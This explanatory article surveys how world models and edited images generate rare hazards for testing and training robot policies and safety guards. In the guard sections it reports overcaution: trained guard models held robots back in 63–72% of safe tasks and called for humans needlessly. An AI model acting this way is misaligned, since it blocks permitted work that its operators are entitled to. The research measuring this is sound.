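# Generating rare and hazardous situations in world models to train robust robots

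## Why dangerous situations are scarce in robot data and what a world model can supply

Robots that handle everyday objects mostly learn from recordings of people steering a robot through the task, and those recordings contain very few accidents. Researchers have begun to fill the gap with world models, which are learned models that predict what a robot will observe next, usually as video. A world model can show a spill or a dropped knife without anyone staging one.

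*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm putting an open bag on a table. The contents may spill if the gripper lets go high above the surface, but a spill is unlikely if the arm lowers the bag first. Both movements can appear as successes in the training recordings, since the person who dropped the bag from a height may have been lucky. Training a robot to copy these recordings would not teach it to favor the gentler movement.

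The policy is the program that chooses the arm's movements from what it observes. In current systems it is usually a deep neural network that engineers train to imitate demonstrations (Agia, 2026, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*). Some policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a large pretrained model and take a written instruction along with the camera images. A rollout is one run of a policy or of a fixed sequence of actions, whether on a real robot, in a physics simulator or inside a world model.

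A rollout is a failure if the robot does not accomplish its task, for example because it spills coffee beans all over the table. A hazard is a condition or event that could injure someone or damage something, whether or not the task succeeds. A robot arm can complete its task of setting down a bag of beans but create a hazard by putting it on a hot stove. It can also fail by missing the bag, without harming anyone. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists "unsafe successes" like the stove case among the data that robotics should collect.

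### Why accidents seldom get recorded

People who demonstrate tasks for robots try to succeed. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people at 13 institutions steered robot arms with hand controllers over 12 months and produced 76,000 successful runs. They marked roughly 16,000 more as "not successful". The release includes those runs, but the dataset's stated size does not count them, and the label does not distinguish a gripper that missed a cup from one that smashed it. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that most datasets in the field lean strongly toward expert successes, and that teams often discard failed runs or label them only coarsely.

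Even a team that kept every run would record few accidents. Suppose an event happens in 1 run out of 10,000. The chance of recording it at least once in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 runs. At DROID's average of about 17 seconds a run, that is nearly 140 hours of robot motion, not counting the time spent resetting the table. At that rate, all 92,000 DROID runs would contain about nine examples, scattered over hundreds of scenes. The real number would probably be lower, because a careful human operator causes fewer accidents than a half-trained policy does.

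A rate of one in 10,000 can arise from ordinary events. If a person reaches into the workspace in one run out of 100, and the gripper independently slips in one run out of 100, both happen in one run out of 10,000. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) note in *FailureGen* that failures can depend on specific combinations of robot motion, object placement and contact, so the less frequent kinds may stay underrepresented even after many repetitions. Yet a thousand robots that each put down 100 bags a day would meet a one-in-10,000 event about ten times a day. Showing that a robot has reduced the rate takes trials on a similar scale.

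Teams can provoke harmless failures on purpose. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) reports 5,202 runs on a two-armed robot, including 4,545 failures, most of which came from people steering the arms. That is about 45 failures for each of its 100 tasks, and each additional failure requires another run on hardware. Failures become more expensive to collect when they can break the gripper or the object it holds.

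The approach cannot be used when people are nearby. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) states that systematically testing scenarios in which robots may harm humans is neither ethical nor legally permissible. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) notes that teaching a robot to behave safely in danger may itself require endangering humans and robots to collect the data. As a partial workaround, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting in simulation and then running physical trials with benign substitutes, explicit stopping procedures and independent emergency intervention. A substitute such as a foam hand can register a contact force but does not react as a person would, and the paper warns against presenting a measured force or an amount of spillage as direct evidence about human injury.

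### How a world model predicts a spill

The term "world model" has several definitions, as O'Brien (2026) notes in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. The article quotes a short one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition, in which the model builds an internal state from past observations and actions, then gives a probability distribution over what follows a chosen action. What follows can include rewards and safety costs as well as images, and some world models never produce images. The ones that matter for generating hazards are mostly video generators conditioned on the robot's actions.

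Two things go into such a model. One is the observation history h: recent frames from each camera, together with the positions of the robot's joints. The other is a planned sequence of actions a, such as "move down, move down, open the gripper", written as numbers. A sample o of future observations comes out:

o ∼ f(· | h, a)

The sign ∼ means "drawn from", and f is the trained network, which represents a distribution over futures. Each draw gives one video. For the bag released high above the table, some draws may show a spill and others a clean landing.

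A world model generates only a short clip at a time. Ctrl-World, the model that Seo and colleagues use for robot arms, generates five future frames for each of three cameras. For a longer rollout, the policy takes the generated frames as input and outputs the next actions, the world model generates the frames that follow, and the loop repeats. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran loops of this kind at Google DeepMind for eight seconds at a time, with four camera views, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*.

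Many of these video generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into video. Training starts from a real clip, which the software mixes with noise:

noisy clip = α × real clip + σ × noise

As the mixture gets noisier, α shrinks and σ grows, until almost nothing of the clip is left. The network receives the mixture along with the history h and the actions a, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise, estimates what to remove, removes a little, and repeats this, perhaps 50 times, until a clean video remains. It uses the history and actions at every step, so the video continues the given scene under the given movements. Veo, Google's video model, denoises a compressed version of the video, which takes less compute.

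The block of random numbers at the start is called the initial noise. It is the only source of randomness in the sampler that Seo and colleagues describe, so the same history, actions and initial noise always give the same video. In the robot arm example, with the history and actions fixed, 57,600 random numbers determine whether the beans spill. Some methods therefore search for initial noise that produces an accident.

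A hand-built physics simulator uses equations of motion to make predictions from the shape, mass and friction that engineers specify for every object. Choromanski and colleagues list the drawbacks: someone has to find or build each object, soft objects and humans are very hard to simulate accurately, and making the rendered images look like real camera images can take months. An open bag of loose beans is close to a worst case for this approach, whereas a video model can start from a photograph of it. However, a video model lacks explicit physical assumptions, such as a friction coefficient, that someone could look up. Wang and colleagues note that engineers can state the conditions under which a physics simulator is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalizes.

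That dependence on data is a particular problem for accidents, which are scarce in a world model's robot data for the same reasons as in a policy's. Sinha and colleagues say that generative world models struggle to predict what they have not seen, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) makes the same point about rare and safety-critical scenarios. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary video may help, since people do film spills, but such video doesn't record robot actions. Released models can also have an optimism bias. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed success-like predictions for actions that had failed in execution. And when Seo and colleagues call a generated spill plausible, they mean that it is likely under the model's learned distribution, which they note need not mean that it is physically possible.

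Even a perfect world model would generate rare events only as often as they occur in reality. If it had learned that a certain spill happens once in 10,000 drops, someone generating videos at random would need 10,000 of them, on average, to see one spill. Seo and colleagues report that one prediction takes several minutes. At three minutes each, a single spill would take 500 hours of computing. Generating videos is safer than running trials on a real table, but the larger advantage is that engineers can set conditions in the model that they could not set on hardware.

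### Four places to intervene

An engineer can change the scene by altering the first frame with image-editing software, for example by putting a child's hand where the bag is about to land. The policy then chooses its own actions in the altered scene. Choromanski and colleagues used this method to place a human hand near a block that the robot had to grab.

Researchers can also change the robot's actions and leave the recorded scene as it is, so that the gripper opens too early or moves too far. Santhosh and colleagues use a world model to replay the movement from a recorded failure in the scene of a recorded success. The resulting clip is evidence of what the mistake leads to, but not of how often this policy makes it, because the policy did not choose the movement.

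A world model can also keep the scene and actions fixed and change only the random outcome. Beans released in the same way from the same height tumble differently depending on the initial noise. This is the intervention that can expose a lucky success, because the recorded movement does not change.

The remaining option is to let an adversary choose the conditions. A search program picks the position of the bag, the lighting or the wording of the instruction, tests the policy, and uses the result to pick the next attempt. The adversary can use any of the other three options, but it also learns where this particular policy is weak. Deliberately searching for situations in which a policy fails or behaves unsafely is called red teaming, with or without an automated adversary. Sinha and colleagues describe it as a way to find weak points and retrain on them, and mention attacks through modified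 text prompts and altered scenes.

All of these interventions distort how often events appear. If half the clips in a generated dataset show a spill, that share reflects how someone built the dataset and can't be used to estimate how often bags spill in kitchens.

### Testing a policy and training one

Engineers can use a generated hazard to test a policy or to train it. In a test, the policy stays fixed, and the result is a list of situations in which it behaved badly or an estimated success rate. If the world model shows a spill that would never happen in reality, someone wastes time trying to reproduce it with a real robot. Failing to show a spill that would happen is worse, because the policy passes the test. Engineers can check some of the predicted failures with little effort. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt several of their generated scenes with props and saw the robot repeat the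 unsafe behavior.

Generated video can also support tests that do not involve a policy's rollouts. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) uses it to benchmark how well AI systems recognize risks and choose a response, because staging the hazards physically is unsafe or impractical.

Training on generated clips changes the policy, so errors in the clips can end up in the robot's behavior. Wang and colleagues observe that a policy trained on imagined experience can retain the world model's biases even if it never uses that model again. Training also needs more information than a test does. A video of beans on the floor shows that an action was bad but doesn't show a better one, so the policy needs a corrected movement or at least a score. Seo and colleagues use a score, giving a successful demonstration less weight in training if the world model, when pushed toward failure, shows the same movement failing.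 Santhosh and colleagues instead use their generated failures to train a detector that watches the robot and raises an alarm. Hazards used to train a policy or a detector are no longer a fair test of it.

Several groups are working on this. The IROM Lab at Princeton wants to use world models to "manufacture the edge cases" that a policy would otherwise meet only in deployment, and then improve the policy on them. SafeWorld, a company that announced $12.2 million in seed funding in October 2026, offers simulated tests of how robots behave around people in rare and dangerous situations. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes turning real environments into simulations for training and evaluation, so that teams find failures earlier and run fewer costly experiments on hardware.

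## Adding hazards to a scene

A generated hazard usually begins as a written description, such as "a power strip lies under a potted plant". Software then turns the description into an image or video that a robot's cameras could have recorded. The edited scenes are therefore limited to hazards that a person or language model has described.

### Where the descriptions come from

Hospital records are one source of hazards. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects reports from a sample of about 100 hospitals with emergency departments. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines these reports with a list of household dangers from a language model, then spreads the dangers over six areas of the home to produce scripts for video clips. ICAT, a method for testing world models, also starts from accident reports.

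*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) uses NEISS and the World Health Organization's disease classification to define seven types of risk: fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. It leaves out collisions, on the view that the robot's motion planning should prevent them. For each type, experts described three to six ways the harm can happen, which gave 24 patterns, such as a combustible object near an open flame. The experts then wrote five to ten scenarios per pattern, and the language model GPT-5.1 produced variants, for a total of about 2,400.

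Each scenario has a type of risk, a hazard and an action that triggers the hazard. For example, a power strip on the floor below a plant is a hazard. The robot triggers it by watering the plant, but can safely move the power strip away.

Injury records miss some hazards because they describe accidents that people had. Pu and colleagues point out that robots fail differently, because they judge space badly and lack physical common sense. Emergency departments also have no reason to record accidents that only damage objects, such as a laptop screen cracking when someone closes it on a pair of scissors.

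Hazard analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, starts from what needs protection instead of from past accidents. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) propose five steps and work through them for a humanoid robot in a kindergarten. Engineers first list everything that needs protection, including the children, the staff and the robot. Next they list how each could be harmed, such as a child standing where an object might fall. They then write a chain of events in which the robot puts a can 2 cm from the edge of a table, a child bumps the table, and the can falls.

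In the fourth step, software builds a 3D copy of the classroom and generates many versions with different tables, cans and lighting. It labels each one as safe if the can stands more than 10 cm from the edge. The last step trains a model on these labeled scenes. Because the proposal uses an ordinary 3D simulation, the software has the can's exact position and can label every scene without error. However, the label only records whether the robot kept the 10 cm rule, not whether 10 cm is enough. The paper reports no experiments.

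Language models can also write the scenarios. For the benchmark *EmbodiSafety*, GPT-5.6 combined options for the robot's body, the camera position, the surroundings, the danger and the correct response, in proportions the team had set in advance. It then expanded each combination into a scene description with a list of facts that must be visible, such as a blade pointing toward a person. Someone can later check the generated video against this list.

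### Still images and scripted videos

Most of this work does not use a world model in the sense of one that predicts the results of a robot's actions. Choi and colleagues generate still images from text. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs of real rooms, because images generated from scratch tend to have too few objects and odd proportions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs from a robot's own cameras.

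The videos in *HomeSafe-Bench* and *EmbodiSafety* show robots moving, but the movement is scripted. If the robot knocks over a glass in the script, the video generator draws it doing so. These clips can test whether a model recognizes danger, but not what a particular policy would have done in that room.

| Work | What it generates | What determines the robot's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Still images from text | Nothing moves |
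| Lu and colleagues | Edited photographs of rooms | Nothing moves |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Edited photographs from robot cameras | Nothing moves |
| Odinokov and Yavorskiy | Scenes in a 3D simulation (proposed) | The simulation |
| Pu and colleagues | Videos from text, plus recordings from a physics simulator | A script, or control of the simulated robot |
| *EmbodiSafety* | Videos from text, cut into single frames | A script |

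### Running a policy inside an edited scene

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the policy itself acts in the edited scene. A Google DeepMind team further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what a two-armed tabletop robot's cameras will show after a given movement.

The team starts with a photograph from the robot's overhead camera and describes a change in plain words, and an image editor makes it. The robot's instruction changes too. In one scene, the original task was to put a banana in a bowl. The editor added a pink brush, and the task became to put the brush in the bowl.

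The policy also needs images from a side camera and a camera on each wrist. If the editor changed these images separately, the brush might have a different shape or position in each one. The team therefore trained another version of Veo 2 to generate these three views from the edited overhead image.

From there, the policy and the world model take turns, with the policy planning one second of movement (50 actions) at a time. Running the policy this way, in closed loop, matters for safety because a danger can depend on what the robot did a few seconds earlier. A person then watches the eight-second video and judges the result.

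### How well the simulator ranked policies

Convincing videos can still lead to the wrong ranking of policies, so the team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In nominal (ordinary) conditions, it tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos, and some were in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and those with higher predicted success rates tended to do better on real robots.

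To measure errors in the ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy i, it considers every other policy j that the simulator placed on the wrong side of i, and takes the largest gap in real success rate. It then averages over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ )

Here R is the real success rate, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranked policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and the simulator swaps the best two. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13, compared with 0 for a perfect ranking.

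The team then edited the scenes in four ways and rebuilt them on real tables as closely as it could. It changed the background with a colored cloth, added a small plush toy, added a large one, or introduced an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in nominal conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Across the kinds of change, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This is a good result, but with so few conditions, a different result in one could change the correlation a lot.

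Comparing five policies on unfamiliar objects worked less well because all five performed badly, with little difference between them. One reason for the failures, visible in the videos, was that the robot often went for a familiar object, such as the banana, when the instruction named an unfamiliar one, such as the brush.

The simulator's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones throughout, whereas Xu and colleagues observed a bias toward optimism in other world models. An engineer could use this simulator to choose between two policies but shouldn't treat its success rates as estimates of real performance. The simulator is also known to model contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

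### The hand and the scissors

The team wanted safety tests in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. An instruction to pour bleach over an electronic device is dangerous however the robot moves, so a simple filter can reject it without simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore screened the proposed scenes and kept only those that contained a hazard, required both the image and the instruction to judge the danger, and left something ambiguous, such as which of several bottles to pick up.

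In one of the resulting videos, a person's hand lies close to a red block and the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot reaches for the block and touches the hand. In another, scissors lie on an open laptop and the instruction is to close it. The robot closes the laptop without removing the scissors, which could break the screen. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

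The repetition establishes that these faults are in the policy and are not artifacts of the world model. It also shows that it is practical for engineers to use many simulated tests to choose the few scenes to set up carefully on hardware.

The team does not report how many edited scenes it ran, how many showed unsafe behavior, or how many it rebuilt, so its results don't establish how often the simulator is right. Rebuilding only the scenes that went wrong also cannot reveal dangers the simulator missed. If a simulator flags 10 scenes out of 100 and all 10 prove dangerous when rebuilt, any number of the other 90 could still be dangerous. To estimate how many, someone would have to rebuild a sample of the scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well.

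Both cases probably also require little physical accuracy from the world model. The danger comes from where the policy sends the arm, and the video only has to show the arm arriving there. The two examples don't show whether the screen would crack or how hard the gripper would press on the hand. Spills or breaking glass would be a harder test, because the danger depends on what the objects do after the robot touches them.

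### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Generating a full video for every test takes a lot of compute. Majumdar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had earlier tried to use only edited photographs to predict where a policy would fail. The two policies they studied picked up objects from a table, and each succeeded in about 65% of nominal trials.

An image editor changed photographs from the start of recorded runs to show 12 new conditions: three colors of light, three colors of table, four unfamiliar objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. The editor made four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images with text and answers in text, picked the best version or rejected all four. This left 100 edited photographs for each condition.

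The next step measures how unfamiliar each photograph is to the policy. The policy's neural network turns every image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and images that the network treats alike have similar embeddings. The anomaly score of an edited photograph is the average distance from its embedding to the few closest embeddings of nominal photographs.

A threshold then turns the scores into a prediction. The researchers set it so that about 35% of nominal photographs score above it, which matches the 35% of nominal trials that fail. For any new condition:

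predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited photographs above the threshold

If 90 of the 100 photographs with a different table height score above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%. The formula assumes the policy fails about as often as it receives an unfamiliar image, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

The results were often hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimeters cut the real success rate of one policy from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the height change would be worse. Across all 12 conditions and more than 500 real trials, the predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

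The researchers consider errors of this size roughly within the noise because they ran only about 20 trials per policy in each condition. This seems right for the first policy but generous for the second. If a policy's true success rate is 0.5, the rate measured over 20 trials will differ from it by about 0.09 on average through chance alone.

Some problems come from the editing. Changing the color of the light did not change the shadows, and separate edits for the overhead and wrist cameras did not show the same new object consistently. Other problems would remain even with perfect images. Making an object heavier without changing its appearance does not change the score. The method also predicts failures without identifying hazards, since a low success rate could mean the robot misses the object or hits the person.

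Majumdar and colleagues used the predictions to decide where to collect more data. They chose the three conditions where they predicted one policy would do worst: blue light, a blue table and the changed table height. They recorded about an hour of real demonstrations in each, or roughly 100 runs, and trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other colors of light and table, where they had collected no new data.

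The researchers used the edited photographs only to choose the conditions for three extra hours of robot data, not to train the policy. The experiment compares the policy before and after training on that data. A better comparison would have been a policy trained on three extra hours from randomly chosen conditions, because some of the gain may come from having more varied data of any kind. Large multiples are also easier to reach from a low starting point such as 10%.

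### Why a guard needs safe scenes too

Edited scenes can also train a guard, a separate VLM that flags dangerous combinations of a scene and the robot's task or next action. A guard that flagged everything would catch every hazard, but it would also stop the robot from doing anything.

If a guard is trained only on dangerous scenes, and every microwave in them has a metal bowl inside, it can get every answer right by treating all microwaves as dangerous. Lu and colleagues therefore create matched pairs. A VLM receives a photograph of a real room, writes a harmless-sounding instruction such as "heat food in the microwave", and plans two edits. One puts a metal bowl in the microwave and the other a ceramic bowl. The room and the instruction are the same in both, so the guard has to use the bowl to tell them apart. The full dataset has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones, which leaves many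 unsafe scenes without a safe partner of their own.

Choi and colleagues also vary the action. Watering the plant is dangerous while the power strip lies below it, but safe once the power strip is gone. Moving the power strip is safe even though the hazard is still in the picture. Examples like this teach a guard that a robot may act near a hazard, and may have to in order to remove it. Other scenes contain two hazards, such as a power strip and an unstable table, and the guard must identify which one the action would trigger.

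*EmbodiSafety* creates a similar contrast by keeping the image and changing the instruction. Of its 351 single images, 290 come with more than one instruction, and the right response can differ from one instruction to another.

### What the guards achieved

Lu and colleagues tested their guard on 512 unsafe and 272 safe images that people had checked. Before training, the larger of their two models detected 68% of the dangers and raised false alarms on 33% of the safe images. After training, it detected 91% and raised false alarms on 13%. GPT-4o-mini detected 88% but raised false alarms on 55%, so comparing only detection rates would have made the two models look almost equal.

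Besides learning from matched pairs, the guard was rewarded during training for drawing a box around the right object before giving its verdict. When the researchers trained the smaller model without this reward, it still detected 91% of the dangers, but its false alarm rate rose from 29% before training to 42%. With the reward, the rate fell to 22%. They did not report results for training without the safe half of each pair, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the pairs.

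In a household simulator, the guard's warnings also raised the share of tasks that a planner completed safely from 30% to 46%.

After training, Choi and colleagues' larger guard judged 71% of held-out generated scenes correctly, up from 58%. On 329 photographs of real places, it scored only 54%, up from 47%. Labeling every photograph risky would also have scored 54%, since 179 of them show a risky combination. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%, but it labeled 83% of the safe combinations risky. People scored 86% on a small sample of the photographs.

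*EmbodiSafety* offers a check on such results by testing the larger *HomeGuard* model on scenes from a different source. The guard held the robot back in 63% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out. This figure is not quite comparable to the 13% above, because *EmbodiSafety* also counts an unnecessary question or precaution as holding back. On sequences of images, which show a task in progress, the guard made the opposite mistake, letting the robot continue in 49% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question, a precaution or human help.

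*EmbodiSafety* also trained its own models on about 40,000 generated examples. After training, the larger model gave fully correct responses to 52% of single images, up from 37%, and 27% of sequences, up from 13%. It no longer accepted any harmful requests. However, it held back in 72% of the sequences in which the robot could safely have continued (41 of 57), up from 47%. It also called for a human in 56% of cases where the robot could have fixed a problem alone, up from 7%.

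None of these results comes from a guard on a physical robot. Choi and colleagues' guard also takes a written action as input, such as "water the plant", but a vision-language-action model outputs arm movements. A guard like this would therefore need a way to identify what the arm is about to do.

### Screening the generated scenes

An image generator can make mistakes that change the correct answer. If the ceramic bowl comes out looking like steel, a matched pair trains the guard to treat steel as safe. Each project therefore has a verifier, an automatic or human check that decides whether to keep a generated image or clip.

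For still images, the check can be fairly simple. Choi and colleagues store each hazard as a set of relations, such as "power strip, beneath, plant pot", and turn each relation into a question about the image. GPT-5.1 answers the questions, and they keep the image only if it shows every relation. Lu and colleagues use one filter to remove distorted images and misplaced objects, such as kitchenware in a bathroom. A second filter checks that the unsafe scene contains the intended danger and that the safe scene contains no other danger.

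Video needs more checking, because the events also have to happen in the right order. For *EmbodiSafety*, GPT-5.6 compared frames from each clip with a list of facts that should be visible, and rejected frames that were blurred, hid an important object or contradicted the description. It then chose a response to each scene without seeing the reference answer, and scenes where the two differed went into the later review. GPT-5.6 had also written the scenes, so it might overlook its own mistakes.

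Human experts therefore reviewed the remaining 1,697 examples alongside a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They removed 65 examples and corrected 71. In one corrected example, about a hot pan, the answer was right but the explanation mentioned a blue flame that was not visible in the image. Three other experts later labeled 320 of the examples without seeing the answers, and their majority vote matched the official answer more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels fit the images. The 4% removal rate is a poor measure of the video generator's reliability, because the automatic checks had already discarded the worst frames.

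Pu and colleagues had people watch the generated clips and discard any that broke basic physical laws. They also added recordings from a physics simulator, which look less real but follow its equations of motion. Two people then marked when the robot in each clip began to move toward danger, when harm became hard to avoid, and when harm occurred. A robot's safety system needs this information because a warning after the second moment comes too late.

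The annotators often disagreed, placing the moment of harm 1.9 seconds apart on average, although the benchmark sets the latest useful moment for a warning only 0.2 seconds before harm becomes hard to avoid. The team had to relabel 238 of the 438 clips. Some of the disagreement may come from clips in which a danger builds up but the video ends before any accident.

Pu and colleagues tested existing VLMs on the clips. InternVL3.5-8B, which had the best overall score, flagged 97% of the clips as dangerous, but in 54% of the clips it gave its warning before the robot had started to do anything dangerous. All 438 clips contain a hazard, so the benchmark cannot measure how often such a model would stop a robot that was acting safely.

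## Turning recorded robot movements into failures

Many accidents start with the robot's own movement, for example when the gripper closes too late or lets go too early. Two projects from 2026 use world models to generate such failures from existing recordings. Dream2Fix takes a successful recording and changes the movement so that the task fails, while FailureGen transplants the movement from a recorded failure.

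### Spoiling a successful recording

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a recorded action. A counterfactual failure is a failure caused by perturbing the recorded actions while keeping the starting situation the same. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dream2Fix to produce these failures in large numbers.

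The software first finds the moment in a recording when the gripper switches between open and closed. It then changes the actions in a short window around that moment, in one of four ways:

- It delays the closing, so the gripper catches the object late or misses it.
- It weakens the closing, so the object may slip out.
- It cancels the closing, so the gripper stays open.
- It shifts the gripper by a random amount along the x and y axes, so the gripper is in the wrong place when it closes.

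The changed actions go into Ctrl-World, which generates a video of what would follow. This only works if the world model responds to small differences in timing and position, so in *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tied each generated frame to the arm's planned pose at that moment. Removing this link made the videos match real recordings less closely. With it, the model generates distinct videos for movements that differ by a few centimeters. They trained the model on both failed and successful runs from DROID.

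Earlier projects altered movements in physics simulators. *FailSafe* (2025) shifts, rotates or freezes a simulated arm partway through a task and saves the run if the task then fails. *DenseReward* (2026) also produces collisions and falling objects. Li and colleagues wanted failures that look more like real camera footage.

### From a shift to a written correction

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the instruction is "Put the lid on the pot." If the software shifts the gripper two steps in the +x direction and three steps in the −y direction just before the grasp, the gripper misses the lid in the generated video. Because the shift is known, the software can reverse it to get the correction, which is two steps in −x and three in +y.

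It stores this as a short list of fields. The result is "fail", the type is "translation", the stage is "pre-grasp", and other fields give the direction and number of steps along each axis. A plain English sentence repeats the advice. Nobody has to watch the video to work out what went wrong.

For the three gripper failures, the correction consists of the right command and when to carry it out. The timing is needed because a gripper that never closes leaves no visible sign of when it should have closed.

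The correction undoes the robot's mistake, but not necessarily its consequences. If the shifted gripper pushes the lid off the table, moving the gripper back three steps will not help. Dream2Fix is better suited to a missed grasp that the robot can retry than to a spill.

### Four checks on each clip

Li and colleagues pass every clip through four verifiers and discard it if it fails any of them.

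One verifier, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the instruction, the original successful clip and the generated clip. It checks whether the generated clip shows a failure and whether it has severe visual errors.

Another checks that the arm in the video moves as it should. It uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two frames and estimates how the gripper moved between them. For the frames I at times t and t + d, the network f estimates the change in the gripper's state s:

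Δŝ = f(Iₜ, Iₜ₊d)

The verifier compares this estimate with Δs = sₜ₊d − sₜ, the change according to the data that Ctrl-World received:

e = ‖Δŝ − Δs‖

The bars denote the length of the difference. If the data specify a movement of 3 cm and the video appears to show only 1 cm in the same direction, the error e is 2 cm. The verifier rejects the clip if e exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using real successful recordings.

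A further network estimates the angle q of each of the arm's seven joints in every frame. From the changes between frames, the software calculates each joint's speed and acceleration. It rejects the clip if, for any joint j at any time t:

qₜ,ⱼ lies outside the joint's limits, or |speedₜ,ⱼ| > τᵥ, or |accelerationₜ,ⱼ| > τₐ

This removes videos in which the arm bends further than a real arm can, or jumps from one position to another. The thresholds τᵥ and τₐ also come from successful recordings.

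The remaining verifier follows a grid of 100 points through the video. It lowers the clip's score if points jump, flicker in and out of view, or drift apart from their neighbors.

The four verifiers removed 41.9% of the clips, leaving more than 120,000, each paired with a correction. Li and colleagues compared generated failures with real successes. The point-tracking scores were almost the same, but the average error in the gripper's position was 0.015 for the failures and 0.008 for the successes. A joint exceeded the speed threshold in 22% of the failures and 11% of the successes, and the acceleration threshold in 46% of the failures and 34% of the successes. Li and colleagues consider these differences moderate. The filter must have used looser limits than this comparison, because 46% of the failures exceeded the acceleration threshold alone, while all four verifiers together removed only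 41.9% of the clips.

### Whether the corrections work

Li and colleagues used the clips to train a VLM to name the failure in a video and write the correction. Its correction accuracy was 81.3% on generated clips that they had held back from training, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4o, the best existing model on this test.

An accuracy of 81.3% does not mean that 81.3% of the corrections were right, because the measure gives partial credit. For a shifted gripper, it averages four scores:

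accuracy = (type + stage + x + y) / 4

Type and stage each score 0 or 1. Each axis scores 0 if the direction is wrong. Otherwise, it starts at 1 and loses a third for each step of error. In the lid example, a model that gave two steps in +y instead of three but got everything else right would score (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅔) / 4, or about 92%. A model that named the right type and stage but moved the gripper in the wrong direction on both axes would score 50%.

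The trained VLM also had an advantage in the test because its training covered the same four failures and list of fields, while GPT-4o only received the format in its prompt.

On a harder test of 100 real recordings from 10 tasks, the trained VLM's correction accuracy fell to 47.2%, still above Gemini 3 Flash's 37.4%. Training on generated failures improved the model's corrections but made it worse at recognizing whether the robot had failed. It judged this correctly in 82% of the recordings, compared with 93% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Li and colleagues had started from, and 98% for Gemini 3 Flash.

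Finally, Li and colleagues tried the corrections on a real robot arm. Software converted each correction into commands, and the robot repeated the movement with the changes. In 50 runs on failures from the real test set, the robot recovered 46% of the time with the trained VLM's corrections and 36% with Gemini's. In another 50 runs on failures from OpenVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, the rates were 40% and 30%.

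If the percentages are out of all 50 runs, a gap of 10 percentage points is five recoveries, and chance would often produce a gap that large. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the robot would have succeeded by simply trying again. Still, some of the VLM's corrections worked on real hardware, even though it had trained only on generated failures.

### Transplanting a recorded failure

In FailureGen, published in November 2026, Santhosh and colleagues use mistakes a robot has already made. In their main test, a two-armed industrial robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. They had 80 recordings: 45 without a failure, 12 in which the robot missed the reel, 13 in which the reel slipped during pickup, and 10 in which the robot dropped it during the handover.

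They set 14 recordings aside and used the other 66 to adapt NVIDIA's world model Cosmos3-Nano to this robot. They trained the model to predict video from movement and movement from video. A group of VLM agents then marked when each failure began and ended.

Next, the software pairs a failed recording, called the donor, with a successful one, called the host. The two must be at the same step of the task, such as the handover, with the robot and objects in compatible positions. The software then replaces part of the host's movement with the donor's.

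Copying the donor's positions directly would not work well, because the host's arm may be somewhere else. FailureGen instead describes each small movement relative to where the gripper already is. If Tₜ is a matrix that represents the gripper's position and orientation at time t, the movement to the next time step is:

ΔTₜ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊₁

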